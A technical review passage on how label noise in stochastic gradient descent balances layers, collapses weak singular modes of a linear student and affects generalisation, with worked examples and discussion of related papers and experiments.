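Chen and colleagues apply this to invariant sets, which are regions of weight space that stochastic gradient descent never leaves, whatever the batches or learning rate. They describe two kinds that occur in most networks. If a hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights are all zero and its activation function maps 0 to 0, its gradient is zero on every example, so its weights stay zero. If two hidden units in a layer have identical weights, they get identical gradients and stay identical. A network with one hidden layer of 100 units has 100 sets of the first kind and 4,950 of the second. Both kinds come from symmetries of the network, since flipping the signs of a unit's weights or swapping two units leaves the loss unchanged or nearly unchanged.

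Gradient noise cannot push weights out of such a set, so its component pointing away from the set has to vanish there. Close by, the noise is roughly proportional to the distance from the set, and the distance behaves like geometric Brownian motion. Chen and colleagues call a set stochastically attractive if weights that start close enough to it stay close forever with a probability as near to 1 as one likes. In one dimension, with the set at zero, the condition is

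L″(0) + D″(0)/2 > 0,

where L is the loss and D is half the variance that the noise adds per unit of time. The second term is never negative, so enough noise can make a set attractive even where L″(0) is negative, at a local maximum of the loss.

One example uses the loss (θ² − 1.5)²/4, which has minima at ±1.22 and a local maximum at 0, with noise cθ dB. The formula predicts that paths collapse to zero when c exceeds √3 ≈ 1.73. In simulations with c = 0.1, the paths settled around the two minima. With c = 1 they spread out towards zero, and with c = 2.5 they all converged on zero, despite the higher loss there.

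The smallest network that behaves this way has one hidden unit and computes w₂σ(w₁x), where σ is the activation function. For label noise of size ζ, Chen and colleagues proved that the point w₁ = w₂ = 0 is attractive if

σ′(0)ηζ²/2 > |Σxᵢyᵢ| / Σxᵢ².

The right side is the slope of the best-fit line through the origin, which is the signal in the data. The simulations used 32 examples with a true slope of 1 and ran 1,000 such networks at each of several noise levels. The share that collapsed rose abruptly at about the predicted noise level.

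After long training on small photographs, several layers of the image classifiers VGG-16 and ResNet-18 also contained large groups of units with nearly the same weights. More label noise left fewer distinct units. Changing the batch size had irregular effects, although in the theory it matters only through the same noise term as the learning rate.

### Four assumptions

For the linear student, Chen and colleagues make four assumptions. Three come from the noise-free theory: white inputs, an aligned start and balanced layers. The fourth fixes the form of the label noise. At step t the label errors are

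Gₜ = Ũ diag(zₜ) ṼᵀX,

where the columns of Ũ and Ṽ are the data matrix's singular vectors and zₜ holds one independent Gaussian number of variance ζ² for each mode. With white inputs, GₜXᵀ is then Ũ diag(zₜ) Ṽᵀ. For the length of one step, the noise changes the strength of each data mode from s̃ to s̃ − z and leaves the singular vectors alone.

In the running example, ordinary label noise, with independent errors in every output, would add equal variance to all 10,000 pairings of an input direction with an output direction. The structured noise affects only the 100 pairings that belong to modes, leaving out the 9,900 that would cause crosstalk. This is the least realistic of the four assumptions, and later work has examined what happens without it.

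Each mode now has only its two strengths a and b, one per layer:

a ← a + ηb(s̃ − ab − z)

b ← b + ηa(s̃ − ab − z)

A single error kicks a by −ηbz, which has variance η²ζ²b². One unit of time contains 1/η steps, so the kicks in it add up to a variance of ηζ²b². In continuous time this gives

da = b(s̃ − ab) dt + √(ηζ²) b dB

db = a(s̃ − ab) dt + √(ηζ²) a dB

Both lines contain the same B because the same error z affects both layers. The noise size and the learning rate enter only through the product ηζ². The equations match the mean and variance of each small discrete update, but they are not a true limit of those updates, because the effect disappears as the learning rate goes to zero at a fixed ζ.

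In the running example, setting ηζ² = 1 at a learning rate of 0.01 gives ζ = 10. This is strong noise. A typical label error is about 1, ten times the size of the fixed errors already in the training outputs, and each step randomly changes a student singular value by about 20%.

### How noise restores balance

The assumption of balanced layers turns out to be unnecessary in the long run. Write e for the error s̃ − ab − z in one update. Squaring both updates and subtracting gives

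new a² − new b² = (a² − b²)(1 − η²e²),

because the two cross terms 2ηabe cancel. Under gradient flow the term η²e² is negligible and the imbalance stays constant. With label noise, e² averages at least ζ² even after the student has fitted the data. The imbalance shrinks by a factor of about 1 − η²ζ² per step, or

a² − b² = (a₀² − b₀²) e^(−ηζ²t)

in continuous time, where a₀ and b₀ are the starting strengths. Chen and colleagues proved this with Itô's formula and call it autobalancing. The decay contains no random term. With ηζ² = 1, the imbalance falls to 1% after 4.6 units of time, or about 460 steps at a learning rate of 0.01.

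Imbalance makes a student lazy, so label noise, which reduces imbalance, should also move it towards learning modes in sequence. Zhang and colleagues proved a similar result for a very wide two-layer linear network with a single output, without assuming aligned noise. Their hidden units start with long input weights and tiny output weights. The noise makes the output weights fluctuate, and each fluctuation shortens the input weights by a matching amount. With high probability, every hidden unit leaves the lazy regime within a number of steps proportional to 1/(σ²η²), where σ is the size of the label noise. The units then turn towards the true solution.

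Batch noise can balance the weights even without label noise. In *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2023) proved a general law for batch noise that applies whenever multiplying one group of weights by a positive number and dividing another group by the same number leaves the loss unchanged. For two single weights, the imbalance decays at a rate equal to the learning rate times the variance of the gradient with respect to their product, divided by the batch size. For the label noise above, this rate is again ηζ². A penalty on large weights adds to it.

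For whole groups of weights, the law balances the gradient noise in the two groups, but not necessarily their norms. When Ziyin and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network, the two layers' noise terms became equal, while their norms became only approximately equal. *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) extends the result to other symmetries. Its main implication is that gradient noise should be balanced between the layers of a deep network at the end of training. Balancing stops once the batch noise vanishes at a perfect fit, so any remaining imbalance stays.

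### The noisy equation for a singular value

The student's singular value is ŝ = ab. With noise, the product rule has a third term, da·db, because both factors move with the same dB. It averages ηζ²ab dt. For balanced weights, the result is

dŝ = 2ŝ(s̃ + ηζ²/2 − ŝ) dt + 2√(ηζ²) ŝ dB.

Without noise this is the equation of the S-shaped curve. The noise seems to pull the student to a value above s̃, since the steady part is zero at s̃ + ηζ²/2. But the random part is proportional to ŝ, so the logarithm gives a better picture of a typical path:

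d ln ŝ = 2(s̃ − ηζ²/2 − ŝ) dt + 2√(ηζ²) dB.

Itô's correction subtracts 2ηζ² from the growth rate of log ŝ, which more than cancels the ηζ² added by the product rule. The remaining drift in log ŝ pulls ŝ towards s̃ − ηζ²/2, which is below the data's value, s̃.

Biologists use the same equation for a population in a crowded and unpredictable environment. It has an exact solution because 1/ŝ obeys a linear equation:

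ŝ(t) = M(t) / (1/ŝ(0) + 2∫₀ᵗ M(τ) dτ), with M(t) = e^((2s̃ − ηζ²)t + 2√(ηζ²)B(t)).

M is a geometric Brownian motion that describes how the mode would grow, relative to its starting value, if nothing limited it. The integral in the denominator sums past growth and limits further growth. With no noise, the formula reduces to the S-shaped curve. When the starting value is very small, the integral has little effect at first, and ŝ(t) is close to ŝ(0)M(t).

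### Where a mode ends up

A mode with s̃ above ηζ²/2 never settles, because new errors keep arriving. After long training its value follows a fixed probability distribution,

p(ŝ) ∝ ŝ^(s̃/(ηζ²) − 3/2) e^(−ŝ/(ηζ²)).

This is a gamma distribution, which has a long tail to the right. Its mean is s̃ − ηζ²/2, its peak is at s̃ − 3ηζ²/2 (or at zero if that is negative), and its variance is ηζ²(s̃ − ηζ²/2). We can also find the mean without the full distribution. Once ŝ fluctuates steadily, ln ŝ has no trend, so the average of 2(s̃ − ηζ²/2 − ŝ) must be zero.

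For the strongest data mode in the running example, s̃ = 2.5 and ηζ² = 1, and the distribution is simply ŝe^(−ŝ). Its mean is 2, its peak is 1 and its variance is 2. The student's value is above 2.5 about 29% of the time and below 0.5 about 9% of the time. Other modes at the same noise level behave as follows:

| Data value s̃ | Long-run mean | Peak | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.25 | 3.75 | 2.75 | 1.94 |
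| 2.5 | 2 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 or less | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mean falls by the same 0.5 in every surviving mode, so weak modes lose a larger share of their strength. Weaker noise shrinks the mean less, but the fluctuations become larger relative to the shrinkage. At ηζ² = 0.1, the mode at 2.5 has a mean of 2.45 and a standard deviation of 0.49, so the fluctuations hide the shrinkage at any one moment.

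The result agrees with the literature on population growth. *A Natural Stochastic SIS Model, Analysis of Moments* (2025) gives the gamma distribution and its mean for the general equation dY = Y(a − bY)dt + σY dB. With the student's coefficients, that mean is s̃ − ηζ²/2.

Corlouer and colleagues find the same random term for label noise in a balanced two-layer student, but they state that the long-run mean lies slightly above the target singular value. Their formula gives the point where the drift, the steady part of the equation, is zero. In the equation of Chen and colleagues, that point is also above the data's value, at 3 for the mode at 2.5, but the mean is 2. The mean is lower because the drift, 2ŝ(3 − ŝ), is curved and pulls ŝ back harder after a rise than after an equal fall. Averaging the drift over a distribution with mean 2 and variance 2 gives 2 × (3 × 2 − 6) = 0, as a steady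 state requires, whereas a mean of 3 would give a negative average. The two papers therefore conflict only if one treats the point of zero drift as the mean.

Ziyin and colleagues have a different objection to the gamma distribution. They regard it as a particular solution that holds for a special initialisation, and say it is unclear whether stochastic gradient descent reaches it. Autobalancing partly resolves this, since an unbalanced mode becomes balanced by itself, but it does not address the alignment at initialisation or the form of the noise.

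### The collapse threshold

If s̃ is below ηζ²/2, the growth rate 2s̃ − ηζ² in the exact solution is negative, and the student's singular value goes to zero from any starting point. This happens even if a and b are not balanced. Their sum a + b and difference a − b each follow their own noisy growth equation, and near zero the logarithms of the two drift at the rates s̃ − ηζ²/2 and −s̃ − ηζ²/2, which are both negative below the threshold.

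With ηζ² = 1 the threshold is 0.5, and about 31 of the running example's 99 noise modes lie below it. The student never learns these modes, although fitting them would lower its training error. It does learn the stronger noise modes, but with smaller singular values.

Collapse is slow for modes just below the threshold. The logarithm of a mode at 0.3 in the data drifts down by 0.4 per unit of time, while its typical random fluctuation grows as 2√t. The drift overtakes the fluctuation after 25 units of time, or 2,500 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. For a mode close to zero in the data, this takes about 4 units.

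No path reaches zero exactly, since the solution is a ratio of positive numbers. According to *Far-from-Equilibrium Time Evolution between two Gamma Distributions* (2017), which studies the same kind of equation, the distribution never becomes stationary above the critical noise level, and its peak keeps moving closer to zero without reaching it. A collapsed mode can therefore grow again if the learning rate later drops, and Chen and colleagues used this effect in their learning-rate experiment.

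The sharp threshold is special to students with two weight matrices. With three balanced matrices, each holds a factor f = ŝ^(1/3) of the mode, and the same derivation gives

df = f²(s̃ − f³) dt + √(ηζ²) f² dB.

For small f, the signal adds s̃f to the growth rate of ln f, while Itô's correction subtracts ηζ²f²/2. As f shrinks, the correction shrinks faster than the signal, so a positive data mode never collapses completely. It can still stay close to zero much of the time. At ηζ² = 1, the strength of a mode with s̃ = 0.3 is below 0.01 about half the time.

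### The equivalent weight penalty

Chen and colleagues also wanted a formula for the average of ŝ at every moment of training. They proposed one without proof. With λ = ηζ²/2, it is

E[ŝ(t)] = (s̃ − λ)e^(2(s̃ − λ)t) / (e^(2(s̃ − λ)t) − 1 + (s̃ − λ)/ŝ(0)).

This is the noise-free learning curve with s̃ − λ in place of s̃. If s̃ is below λ, the curve falls to zero.

A common form of regularisation produces the same curve. Suppose training has no gradient noise, but the loss includes an extra term (λ/2)(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²), which penalises large weights. Each weight then gets an additional pull towards zero in proportion to its size, and the equation for one strength becomes

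da/dt = b(s̃ − ab) − λa.

For balanced weights this gives dŝ/dt = 2ŝ(s̃ − λ − ŝ), whose solution is the conjectured formula.

For a balanced mode, a² + b² = 2ŝ, so the penalty on the weights equals λ times the sum of the student's singular values. In each mode, the student minimises (s̃ − ŝ)²/2 + λŝ. The best ŝ is s̃ − λ, or zero if that is negative, a rule statisticians call soft thresholding. In the running example λ = 0.5, so the penalised student's strongest mode ends at exactly 2, and every mode with s̃ below 0.5 ends at zero.

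The penalty also makes the imbalance between layers, a² − b², decay at the rate 2λ, which equals the rate ηζ² caused by gradient noise. The collapse threshold and the long-run mean are the same in both cases. However, a single noisy student fluctuates around the mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 1.41, while the penalised student does not fluctuate.

### Testing the conjectured average

The formula gives the right mean after long training and the right curve when there is no noise. To test it in between, one can average the noisy equation itself. The random part averages to zero, which leaves

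dE[ŝ]/dt = 2(s̃ + ηζ²/2)E[ŝ] − 2E[ŝ²].

If every run starts at the same value ŝ(0), then E[ŝ²] = ŝ(0)² at time zero, and the initial slope is 2ŝ(0)(s̃ + ηζ²/2 − ŝ(0)). The conjectured formula has an initial slope of 2ŝ(0)(s̃ − ηζ²/2 − ŝ(0)), which is too small by 2ηζ²ŝ(0), so the conjecture cannot hold exactly at early times.

For the conjecture to hold at any later time, the two equations must agree, which requires the variance of ŝ to equal ηζ² times its mean. The gamma distribution has this property, but a student with a definite initial value has zero variance at the start.

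The gap between the conjectured curve and the true average is large when ŝ(0) is small. For s̃ = 2.5, ηζ² = 1 and ŝ(0) = 0.001, the average initially grows like e^(6t), while the conjectured curve grows like e^(4t). At t = 0.5, ignoring the term that limits growth gives an upper bound of 0.0201 on the true average. Overestimating that term, by computing the second moment as if growth were unlimited, gives a lower bound of 0.0195. The conjectured value is 0.0074.

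The conjectured curve describes the median student early in training. From a tiny start, ŝ(t) is close to ŝ(0)M(t), and half the Brownian paths are above zero at any given time. The median is therefore about ŝ(0)e^((2s̃ − ηζ²)t), which matches the conjecture's early growth. The mean is higher because a minority of runs learn the mode much sooner. Later the conjectured curve rises above the median and approaches the mean. In the example, it ends at 2 while the median ends at 1.68.

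Population modellers had met the same difficulty. In *Gompertz and logistic stochastic dynamics* (2020), Cufaro Petroni, De Martino and De Siena discuss using medians to recover a noise-free growth law from a noisy one. In a companion paper, *Logistic and θ-logistic models in population dynamics* (2020), they say that the median does this properly for the Gompertz model, a related growth equation, but that the same cannot be said for the logistic equation, which the student follows.

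The companion paper also gives the exact average solution of the logistic equation at every time, as a multiple integral that apparently has to be evaluated numerically. In its worked example, the average rises steadily from 0.1 to a long-run value of 0.5. In those units, the true initial slope is 0.09, while the formula of Chen and colleagues would give 0.04.

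## Whether collapse improves generalisation (from 2023)

Label noise holds weak modes near zero. This can lower the test error in the running example, where the weak modes are all noise, but label noise also keeps the surviving modes fluctuating, which moves the student away from the teacher. Chen and colleagues argue that the benefit comes after a drop in the learning rate, when the surviving modes fluctuate less and the collapsed ones have not yet grown back.

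### Test error while the noise is on

The test error depends on the average of ŝ and the average of ŝ², and the gamma distribution gives both. Write λ for ηζ²/2. After long training, a mode with s̃ above λ has mean s̃ − λ and variance 2λ(s̃ − λ), so

E[ŝ²] = (s̃ − λ)² + 2λ(s̃ − λ) = s̃² − λ².

A surviving noise mode therefore adds s̃² − λ² to the squared distance from the teacher, and a collapsed one adds nothing. The teacher's mode adds

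s̃² − λ² − 2s̄O(s̃ − λ) + s̄²,

which in the running example is 2.75 + 3λ − λ² for λ up to 2.5. Summing over the noise bulk gives the long-run test error at each noise level:

| ηζ² | Teacher's mode | All noise modes | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.75 | 99 | 25.4 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 79.5 | 20.9 |
| 2 | 4.75 | 40.9 | 11.4 |
| 3 | 5.00 | 9.5 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 4.75 | 0 | 1.19 |
| 5 or more | 4.00 | 0 | 1 |

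Label noise removes nearly all the damage from overfitting, but the test error doesn't fall below 1, the error of a student that always outputs zero, at any noise level. At ηζ² = 4 the collapse threshold is 2, the upper edge of the bulk, so no noise mode survives. The teacher's mode then has mean 0.5 and variance 2. Without the fluctuations, its squared distance from the teacher would be 2.75 and the test error would be 0.69. The variance raises the squared distance to 4.75 and the test error to 1.19.

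A surviving mode is better than no mode only if λ is below 2s̄O − s̃, which for square matrices is s̄ − 3/s̄. This limit rises with the teacher's singular value s̄, so a stronger teacher allows more noise. For s̄ = 2 the limit is 0.5, far too low to remove the bulk. With λ = 2, the surviving mode is useful only if s̄ is above 3. Even at s̄ = 4, the test error while the noise is on is 0.82, compared with a best possible 0.12.

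The equivalent weight penalty has the same mean and no fluctuations, so at λ = 2 it gives 0.69 directly. In the running example, it works best at a λ of about 1.7, which leaves the teacher's mode at 0.78 and the strongest noise modes at 0.28, giving a test error of 0.59.

### Lowering the learning rate

The size of the fluctuations depends on the product ηζ², so lowering the learning rate to η′ reduces them even if the label errors stay the same. It also lowers the collapse threshold to η′ζ²/2. In the running example, lowering the learning rate so that ηζ² falls from 4 to 0.4 lets the teacher's mode rise to a mean of 2.3 with variance 0.92. If the noise modes are still near zero, the test error is then 0.83, and it falls to 0.70 at ηζ² = 0.04. Its limit as ηζ² goes to zero is 0.69, the error of a student that has learned only the teacher's mode, at its full data strength of 2.5.

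The noise modes stay near zero only for a time, because most of them are now above the lower threshold. The growth rates that Chen and colleagues derived show how long this takes. During a noisy phase of length t₁, the logarithm of a collapsing mode falls on average by (ηζ² − 2s̃)t₁. After the drop it rises at the rate 2s̃ − η′ζ². The mode is back at its earlier strength after a time

t₂ = t₁ (ηζ² − 2s̃) / (2s̃ − η′ζ²),

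provided the denominator is positive. For a cut from 4 to 0.4, the delays are:

| Data value s̃ | Change in ln ŝ per unit of time, before the drop | After the drop | t₂/t₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | −0.2 | +3.4 | 0.06 |
| 1.5 | −1 | +2.6 | 0.38 |
| 1 | −2 | +1.6 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | −3 | +0.6 | 5 |
| 0.2 or less | −3.6 or lower | 0 or negative | never |

After a tenfold cut in the learning rate, each unit of time takes ten times as many steps. Suppose the noisy phase lasts 10,000 steps at a rate of 0.01, or 100 units of time. A noise mode at 1.5 then needs about 38 units to recover, or 38,000 steps at the new rate of 0.001.

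The teacher's mode recovers much faster, although it often starts from a low value. At ηζ² = 4 its gamma distribution is concentrated near zero, with a median of about 0.01. A run at the median regains half of the data value about one unit after the drop, and nine in ten runs do so within about four units. The test error then stays nearly flat until the noise modes return.

The formula describes the average drift, but random fluctuations matter near the threshold. Over 100 units, the logarithm of a mode typically fluctuates by 4 × √100 = 40. The mode at 1.5 drifts down by 100, so it has very probably collapsed. A mode at 1.9 drifts down by only 20 and may still be sizeable when the rate drops. About four noise modes in the running example lie between 1.8 and 2, and one at 1.9 would add 0.9 to the test error once it regrew. A longer noisy phase helps collapse these modes, as does raising ηζ²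 somewhat above 4, as long as it stays below 5, where the teacher's mode collapses too.

A long enough noisy phase can make collapse permanent on a computer, because the usual 32-bit floating-point format rounds numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵ to zero, and a mode at exactly zero cannot regrow.

### Comparison with early stopping and optimal shrinkage

Noise followed by a drop works like a hard threshold at ηζ²/2. Modes above it end up near their full data strength, and modes below it are missing for as long as the delay lasts. The best such threshold for square matrices is the one Gavish and Donoho derived, 4/√3 ≈ 2.309, which corresponds to ηζ² ≈ 4.62. But the method cannot correct the inflated strength of the modes it keeps. In the running example it therefore does worse than methods that leave the teacher's mode below its data value:

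| Student | Teacher's mode | Strongest noise modes | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for every input | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Noise on, ηζ² = 4 | mean 0.5 | 0 | 1.19 |
| After a drop to ηζ² = 0.4 | mean 2.3 | near 0 for a time | 0.83 |
| After a drop to almost no noise | 2.5 | near 0 for a time | 0.69 |
| Early stopping, start 0.001 | 1.02 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Best weight penalty | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
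| Optimal shrinkage | 1.5 | 0 | 0.44 |

With a noisy phase, the choice of when to stop training matters less than it does with early stopping. The error of a noise-free student that starts at 0.001 rises from its minimum of 0.61 to 0.97 in about 26 steps. After a noisy phase, the student can train for thousands of steps at about the same error.

The two methods can also work together. After the drop, the teacher's mode regrows and passes through 1.5. If the noise modes are still near zero at that moment, the error is close to 0.44. Each run reaches this point at a different time, so finding it requires held-out data. A noisy phase therefore acts much like a smaller starting strength.

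The effect of the inflated strength depends on the teacher. A teacher value of 4 appears in the data as 4.25, and its error after a drop to almost no noise is 0.14, close to the optimum of 0.12. A teacher value of 1.5 appears as 2.17, which survives at ηζ² = 4. Its regrown mode gives an error of 1.48, which is worse than the error from outputting zero.

### The linear experiment

Chen and colleagues tested the mechanism in simulations that met all four of their assumptions. The student had 64 inputs and 64 outputs and trained on 1,024 examples. The teacher had rank 8, with singular values spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, and the fixed errors in the training outputs had a standard deviation of 0.5. After a warm-up of 1,000 steps, the student trained for 50,000 steps at a learning rate of 3.0 and then for 10,000 steps at 0.3. The curves are averages over 256 runs on the same dataset.

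Students trained with larger label noise ended with a lower test loss. Before the drop, their singular values were further below the data's, and more of them were close to zero. After the drop, the surviving modes regrew, and the collapsed ones took longer to escape from zero, as the theory predicts.

The late drop and short quiet phase favour the noisy students. Measured as learning rate times steps, the noisy phase lasted 150,000 and the quiet phase 3,000, a ratio of 50 to 1. According to the delay formula, a collapsed mode could return during the quiet phase only if its data value was within about 2% of the collapse threshold. The experiment therefore shows that collapse has a benefit, but not how long the benefit lasts.

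The published settings also leave the detection threshold uncertain. The inputs are described as scaled so that XXᵀ is the identity (printed as XᵀX, which cannot be the identity with 1,024 examples and 64 inputs). Taken literally, this scaling gives each entry of the noise matrix a standard deviation of 0.5, so the noise's singular values reach 2 × 0.5 × √64 = 8. The detection threshold is then 4, far above the teacher's largest singular value of 1, so the data's singular vectors would contain almost no information about the teacher.

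The learning rate is also a problem. Near a fitted mode with balanced layers, one step multiplies a small error by 1 − 2ηs̃, so training is stable only if η is below 1/s̃. At η = 3.0, training is unstable near every mode with s̃ above 0.33, which includes all the teacher's modes.

Both problems would disappear if the inputs had unit variance and the loss were averaged over examples and outputs. The bulk would then end at about 0.25, below all the teacher's modes, and the effective learning rate would be far smaller. These choices also change the effective values of η and ζ, so the description is not enough to calculate which modes should collapse. The experiment confirms the direction of the effect but does not test where the threshold lies.

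A second version replaced the label noise with small batches, and students trained with smaller batches generalised better. The noise from small batches lacks the special structure that the theory assumes. It persists throughout training because the student cannot fit most of the label errors.

### Image classifiers

In the same paper, Chen and colleagues tested the idea on VGG-16, trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes). These networks have no data matrix, so they counted independent neurons instead of modes. They first discarded neurons whose weights were below 10% of the largest in their layer, then treated two of the remaining neurons as identical if their weights differed by less than 10% of their size.

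After 100,000 steps, networks trained with higher learning rates generally had fewer independent neurons. In VGG-16, the reduction was large where the number of channels doubles from 256 to 512, which suggests that collapse removes excess capacity.

The main experiment varied how long both networks trained at a high learning rate of 0.1. Their training loss and test accuracy had levelled off by step 10,000. Chen and colleagues saved copies after 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 steps and continued training each at a rate of 0.01. Copies whose rate dropped later had fewer independent neurons at the drop and higher final test accuracy. The theory predicts this pattern, since collapse continues after the loss has stopped changing.

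The irregular effect of batch size in these networks fits the theory less well. Chen and colleagues suggest that sampling without replacement and random changes to the input images may be responsible.

The experiments do not separate the effect of gradient noise from the other effects of a long phase at a high learning rate. All runs used momentum of 0.9, data augmentation and weight decay of 0.0005, which pulls every weight towards zero at each step. With the usual form of momentum, the effective learning rate is ten times the nominal one. At a nominal rate of 0.1, weights with no gradient opposing the decay then shrink by a factor of e^(−0.0005) per step. After 10,000 steps they are 0.7% of their original size, far below the 10% cutoff for a vanishing neuron, and after 40,000 steps they are about two billionths. The same decay acts on the difference between two neurons' weights. Weight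 decay alone could produce some of the collapse, and a run without it would be the natural control.

*Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar, 2026) is a theoretical study of very wide networks with one hidden layer, trained with weight decay and random noise added to the weights. As the noise goes to zero, the hidden neurons of the trained network point in a finite number of directions, however wide the network is. The bound on this number depends only on how many ways a flat boundary can split the training inputs into two groups. So with weight decay, collapse onto a few distinct neurons does not require strong noise.

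Fewer neurons and better accuracy may also share a cause, without one producing the other. *Deep Weight Factorization* (2025) studies networks in which each weight is a product of several factors, much like the modes of a deep linear student. A small image classifier with four factors per weight became sparse only if the learning rate was large enough. With a smaller rate, it generalised as well as a network with 99.4% of its weights removed, without becoming sparse itself. A constant large rate made networks sparse, but they did not generalise well. When the rate was lowered in steps, networks first became sparse, then generalised well after the rate dropped. This sequence matches the account of Chen and colleagues, but the network trained at the smaller rate shows that good accuracy does not always need collapse.

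Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, propose another reason why large rates help. They trained networks on images with a misleading shortcut, such as digits whose colour usually matches the correct answer in training but not in the test. Large rates made the networks rely less on the shortcut and also made them easier to prune. Their preferred explanation is that a network trained with a large rate makes confident mistakes on the few training examples that contradict the shortcut, and these mistakes teach it to use the real feature. They also present evidence that the known benefit of large rates on ordinary image sets comes partly from reducing reliance on hidden shortcuts.

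### Training on data seen only once

The mechanism of Chen and colleagues needs a fixed training set, because it depends on the student overfitting errors that recur throughout training. In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) studied online learning, where each example appears only once. They trained one image classifier on CIFAR-5m, a set of five million synthetic images similar to CIFAR-10, and another on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. They also trained GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million weights, on web text. The ImageNet runs only approximated the online setting, because they made ten passes through the data with augmentation. The study compared batch sizes at equal numbers of steps, both online and on smaller datasets that the networks saw many times.

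With repeated data, small batches eventually gave lower test loss than large ones. In online training, large batches were better at every stage, and the only advantage of small batches was that each step took less computation.

They then tested whether noise leads the network to a different solution or only slows it down. One GPT-2 run used batches of 64 for the first 60% of training and batches of 512 afterwards. Its loss fell sharply at the switch, and its curve then nearly matched that of a run with large batches from the beginning, shifted in time. The image classifier on CIFAR-5m behaved the same way, except that the curves matched without a time shift.

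The networks' predictions converged along with their loss. Vyas and colleagues compared the probabilities that two networks assign to each possible answer. After the switch, the formerly noisy network differed from a low-noise network about as much as two low-noise networks with different random starts differed from each other. Vyas and colleagues call the shared route the golden path. They did not extend the claim to the weights, which are hard to compare because neurons can be inactive or reordered.

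The linear student explains why the two results are compatible. If every example is new, there is no fixed noise matrix Z, and the data matrix is the teacher itself, with O = 1 and no noise modes. At a constant noise level the test error for a rank-one teacher is

λ(2s̄ − λ) / s̄²

for λ up to s̄. With a teacher value of 2 and ηζ² = 1, this is 0.44, and all of it comes from the gradient noise. The error rises with λ, so noise only does harm, and the student recovers when the noise stops, since the teacher's mode is above the collapse threshold. At ηζ² = 4 the threshold equals the teacher's singular value and the mode collapses.

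Corlouer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for deeper linear networks trained on fresh data. Stochastic gradient descent took longer than ordinary gradient descent but learned the modes in the same order, strongest first. Without label noise, the strongest mode ended at the teacher's value. They did not settle when the golden path holds more generally.

Vyas and colleagues limit their claim to the noise from small batches. They do not conclude that regularisation is useless online, since weight decay improved some of their online runs. Their GPT-2 experiments used Adam, which rescales each weight's gradient, without weight decay.

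The choice of optimiser can change the answer. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, studied Muon, a recent optimiser that replaces every nonzero singular value of the gradient matrix with 1 before each update. In a two-layer linear student with an aligned start and no noise, this gives

dŝ/dt = √ŝ · sign(s̃ − ŝ).

Every mode grows at a speed that does not depend on its data value, so signal and noise rise together until each mode reaches its target. With strong gradient noise, the sign of s̃ − ŝ plus the noise is positive only slightly more often than negative, by an amount roughly proportional to s̃ − ŝ. After a change of time scale, the average update becomes

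dŝ/dt = √ŝ (s̃ − ŝ),

and stronger modes are faster again. This is a different benefit from collapse, because the noise restores the order of learning instead of eliminating weak modes. For ordinary gradient descent, their noise changes nothing on average. They take the learning rate to zero at a fixed noise level, which also removes collapse.

In a 20-layer linear network with diagonal weight matrices, the sign-based update without noise reached a low training loss but missed the true solution, which had only five nonzero coefficients. Training with small batches or added noise recovered that solution. When Jacobs and Burkholz trained an image transformer on ImageNet with Muon, smaller batches produced weight matrices with lower effective rank (a count of the directions that matter), and larger batches tended to lower validation accuracy.

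A language model with 162 million weights showed the same trend on 3.2 billion tokens of text, but the effect was small. Quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank by 0.6%, from 42,928 to 43,182, and by 0.3% when the learning rate grew with the batch. All runs processed the same amount of text, so the runs with the smallest batches also made four times as many updates as those with the largest. Vyas and colleagues held the number of updates fixed, so their comparison isolates the effect of noise better.

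## What changes when gradient noise is not aligned with the data (2024 to 2026)

The exact results on collapse assume aligned label noise, which in the running example acts on only 100 of the 10,000 pairings of input and output directions. In *SGD vs GD*, Varre and colleagues argue that this assumption omits a repulsive force between singular values. Noise in the other 9,900 pairings averages to zero, but it still pushes large singular values up and small ones down.

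We can see why from a 2×2 matrix with 2 and 1 on the diagonal and the same random number x in the other two corners. At x = 0 the singular values are 2 and 1, and at x = 0.5 or x = −0.5 they are about 2.21 and 0.79. An off-diagonal disturbance widens the gap whatever its sign, so repeated disturbances do not cancel. Each singular value shifts by roughly x² divided by the gap, so the repulsion is strongest between values that are close together.

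### A volume that gradient flow preserves

The smallest student that shows the effect of general noise on the layers has one input, one output and two hidden units. Its weights form two vectors in the plane, a from the input and b to the output, and the student's map is their dot product. If e is the error on one example, including any fresh label error, a training step is

a ← a + ηeb and b ← b + ηea.

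The step multiplies the area of the parallelogram that the two vectors span by 1 − η²e², the same factor that shrinks the imbalance between two layers. Like the imbalance, the area therefore stays constant under gradient flow and decays under label noise, at a rate of at least ηζ², until the two vectors lie along one line.

For a student with n inputs, m outputs and d hidden units, Varre and colleagues stack the weights into one matrix,

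Θ = [W₁ | W₂ᵀ],

which has d rows and one column for every input and every output. The determinant of ΘᵀΘ is the squared volume that these n + m columns span. Gradient flow takes the form dΘ/dt = ΘJ, where J contains the error W̃ − W₂W₁ and its transpose in two corner blocks and zeros elsewhere. The logarithm of the determinant changes at twice the sum of J's diagonal entries. Those are all zero, so the determinant stays constant.

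With independent errors of variance ζ² in every label at every step, and white inputs, their second theorem gives

det(ΘᵀΘ) at time t = (its starting value) × e^(−2ηζ²nmt).

The weights follow random paths, but the determinant decays along a fixed curve that does not depend on the data. The signal strengthens some combinations of weights and weakens others by the same factor, so it does not affect the product of all the singular values of Θ.

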